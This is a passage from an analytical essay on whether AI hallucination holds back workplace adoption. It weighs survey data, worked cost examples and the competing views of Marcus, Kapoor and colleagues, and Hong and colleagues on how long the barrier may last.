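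The largest obstacle to deployment may be the firms themselves. In the 2026 survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's earnings, about the same share as the year before. Tara Balakrishnan, a contributor to the report, writes that the limit is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". Nearly three-quarters of high performers had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. This correlation is weak evidence that reorganising causes the profit, because McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns and firms that already profit from AI have more reason to reorganise around it.

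Checking the model's output could account for some of the gap between the 80% and the 37%. Suppose a model saves a paralegal 40 minutes on a draft, but the lawyer who signs it spends an extra 30 minutes looking for invented clauses. If the paralegal costs the firm £40 an hour and the lawyer £150, the firm saves about £27 on the paralegal's time and loses £75 on the lawyer's. The paralegal can truthfully say that AI has made her more productive, even though the firm is £48 worse off. The survey can't show how often this happens, because it did not follow a piece of work from one person to the next.

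### Occupations where errors cost more

If the consequences of errors deter people from using models, use should be lower in occupations where errors do more harm. *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024), a survey of Danish workers in 11 occupations, seems to fit this. It found that 79% of software developers had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of financial advisers. People usually discover mistakes in code sooner than bad financial advice, which can cost a client her savings.

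But the two occupations differ in many other ways. The workers often named employers' restrictions and a need for training as obstacles, and a bank may restrict ChatGPT to protect customers' data rather than to prevent errors. Use also depends on the kind of work. Suppose a marketer and a nurse are equally worried about errors, and both use a model for half of their writing. If writing takes up 60% of the marketer's week and 20% of the nurse's, the marketer uses the model for 30% of her work and the nurse for 10%.

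Comparing industries is also weak evidence on whether hallucination holds back deployment. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 39% of healthcare respondents said their organisation had used AI coding tools to build software that it would otherwise have bought, the second-highest share after technology's 41%. But only 47 people in healthcare answered that question, and the software may have had nothing to do with treating patients.

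A better study would compare tasks within one job. If pharmacists with the same employer, software and privacy rules used models freely for invitations to training sessions but rarely for dose summaries, the consequences of errors would be a more likely explanation. Dose summaries also require different knowledge, so the study would ideally also follow the same tasks before and after an update that changed a model's hallucination rate but not its price. It should record checking separately from use, because a pharmacist who has a model draft every dose summary and verifies every line would count as a heavy user in most surveys, even though she spends a good deal of time checking for hallucinations.

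### How long the barrier might last

Marcus holds that hallucination is built into the way language models work. He argues that they would make some errors even with perfect training data, because the process that lets them generalise to new cases also produces false statements. He expects AI to do better eventually, but probably with a different design that treats facts as "first-class citizens" rather than as a hoped-for by-product of enough data.

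Marcus's view would gain support if error rates levelled off despite larger models and better training, then dropped when developers changed the design. It is hard to test as it stands, because "some errors" could mean a rate low enough for nearly any office. The theorems that hallucination is inevitable have the same limitation. It is also unclear what would count as a different design. A language model that looks up every figure in a database already treats those figures as facts, and both Marcus and his critics could claim it as a success. They would need to agree in advance on a task, an error rate and what the system may contain.

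Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but believe the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI changes society. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If they are right, use at established firms should rise only slowly after a steep fall in hallucination, and firms with access to the same model should get very different results from it.

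They also see a growing gap between models' performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Their position partly overlaps with the worry about hallucination, because false statements are most likely to go unnoticed in work that is hard to verify.

Others expect the barrier to fall one task at a time. Hong and colleagues predict that people will hand over more tasks as models come to match human work on them. Epoch had to drop a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group has partly automated that step in its daily work. But the task is easy, Epoch is a small organisation that knows AI well, and someone still has to glance at each chart because some are not acceptable. Software that compared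 claims with sources could have the same effect without better models, because people would spend less time checking.

The three views differ most clearly on what should happen over the next few years:

| View | Hallucination rates | Use at work |
|---|---|---|
| The fault lies in the method (Marcus) | Level off until developers adopt a different design | Checking remains necessary wherever errors are costly |
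| Organisations set the pace (Kapoor and colleagues) | May keep falling quickly | Rises slowly, and differs widely between firms with the same model |
| Better models and cheaper checks remove the barrier (Hong and colleagues, in part) | Keep falling, without a new design | Jumps in each task soon after models meet the human standard, while review time per draft falls |

So far the surveys fit Kapoor and colleagues best, since models improved greatly between mid-2025 and mid-2026 while the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at about 37%. But the latest survey ended in June 2026, five months before Claude Fable 5.2 came out, and its respondents were describing the year before that. If the share is still near 37% in 2028, with models that complete most freelance projects to a professional standard, slow organisations would explain this much better than unreliable models.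 If the share rises, mainly because of firms that have cut their review time, checking was probably a large part of what held the others back.
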